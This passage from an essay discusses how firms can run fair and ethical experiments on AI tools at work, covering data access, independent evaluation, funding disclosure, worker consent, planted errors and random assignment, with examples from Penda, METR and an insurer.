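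Access to the data lets other researchers look for mistakes and try different analyses. If the records contain private letters or medical notes, the firm can let outsiders work on them in a secure room instead of releasing them. At a conference in October 2026, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that reproducing a test might also require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

Independent experts can grade errors without knowing who used AI, as the physicians did at Penda. Someone outside the firm should also draw the sample. If the insurer's managers choose which letters the experts read, they can leave out the worst ones without the experts knowing.

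Disclosing funding is the easiest safeguard but also the weakest, because it warns readers of a possible bias without showing how large the bias is or which other trials the sponsor dropped. Disclosures should cover free licences and computing as well as money. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens to run the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Even an evaluator with no financial ties needs the company's permission to do another evaluation.

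### Consent

Workers may be free to ignore the tool without being free to leave the study. Nobody in the Copilot experiment had to use the assistant, but Microsoft's software recorded the work of both groups. Workers may also find it hard to refuse a request from the people who set their pay. The insurer could let an outside researcher ask its clerks to take part and keep the names of those who refuse from their managers.

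An employer running an experiment should ask clerks whether they will take part before randomly assigning them to groups. If it asks afterwards, clerks who dislike their group may be the ones to refuse, and the two groups will no longer be alike. Asking first keeps the comparison fair, but the result then describes only clerks who were willing to take part. METR had this problem when programmers declined to work without AI.

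Clerks also need to know who will see their records. The Chinese medical-device company threatened to fine employees who sent too few queries, and Penda told its clinicians how they ranked on unresolved warnings. Penda's ranking may have made the tool more useful, but a clerk who expects her manager to judge her by her figures has a reason to pad them or hide mistakes. Keeping individual records from managers protects the measurements as well as the staff. If auditors find a letter that wrongly promises flood cover, the insurer must correct it, but the manager doesn't need to know who wrote it.

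Planted errors raise a similar problem, since they work by deceiving the people who check the drafts. The insurer can warn clerks that some drafts will contain deliberate mistakes, without saying which drafts. But the warning may make clerks more careful than usual, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

Mistakes harm customers, who rarely have any say in the trial. A firm can at least tell them when they are dealing with an AI agent and let them ask for a person. This may lower the agent's ratings, but a firm that plans to be open with its customers needs ratings from people who know the agent is an AI.

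A lottery is a fair way to allocate a tool when there are too few licences or when nobody knows which group will do better. This can be hard in practice, as in Penda's comparison group, where warnings about a patient who died were hidden. Withholding them was defensible because nobody had shown that such warnings helped patients, but it would have been wrong if earlier trials had found a clear benefit. An independent doctor could monitor the hidden warnings and step in when a patient seems to be in danger, although the trial would then understate the tool's benefit.

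Imposing a tool at random is wrong when the firm already has good reason to expect serious harm, for example when the tool is an unsupervised agent that can cancel people's insurance. Random assignment can also cost workers money, for example when clerks earn a bonus for each letter. In that case, the insurer should pay both groups the same bonus during the trial.

Firms change their software and scripts all the time, so they have a reasonable case for running routine product tests without asking anyone. If an insurer may give all 200 clerks a new tool without permission, it seems odd that it would need permission to give it to 100 and find out whether it works. An untested rollout exposes the customers of twice as many clerks to any fault, and the insurer is less likely to notice the fault. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer and colleagues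 (2019) found that people often object to a randomised test of two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody.

But this argument works only if both options are acceptable for everyone, and in a routine product test the firm usually makes that judgement alone. American federal rules on research ethics mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds, so a company's test of its own product may get no outside review. An experiment can also involve steps that an ordinary software update does not, such as keeping months of records on individual workers. A general notice to staff is probably enough for a comparison of two email templates. But if a mistake could leave a policyholder without cover or a clerk without a job, the firm should get an outside review and give its workers a real chance to refuse.
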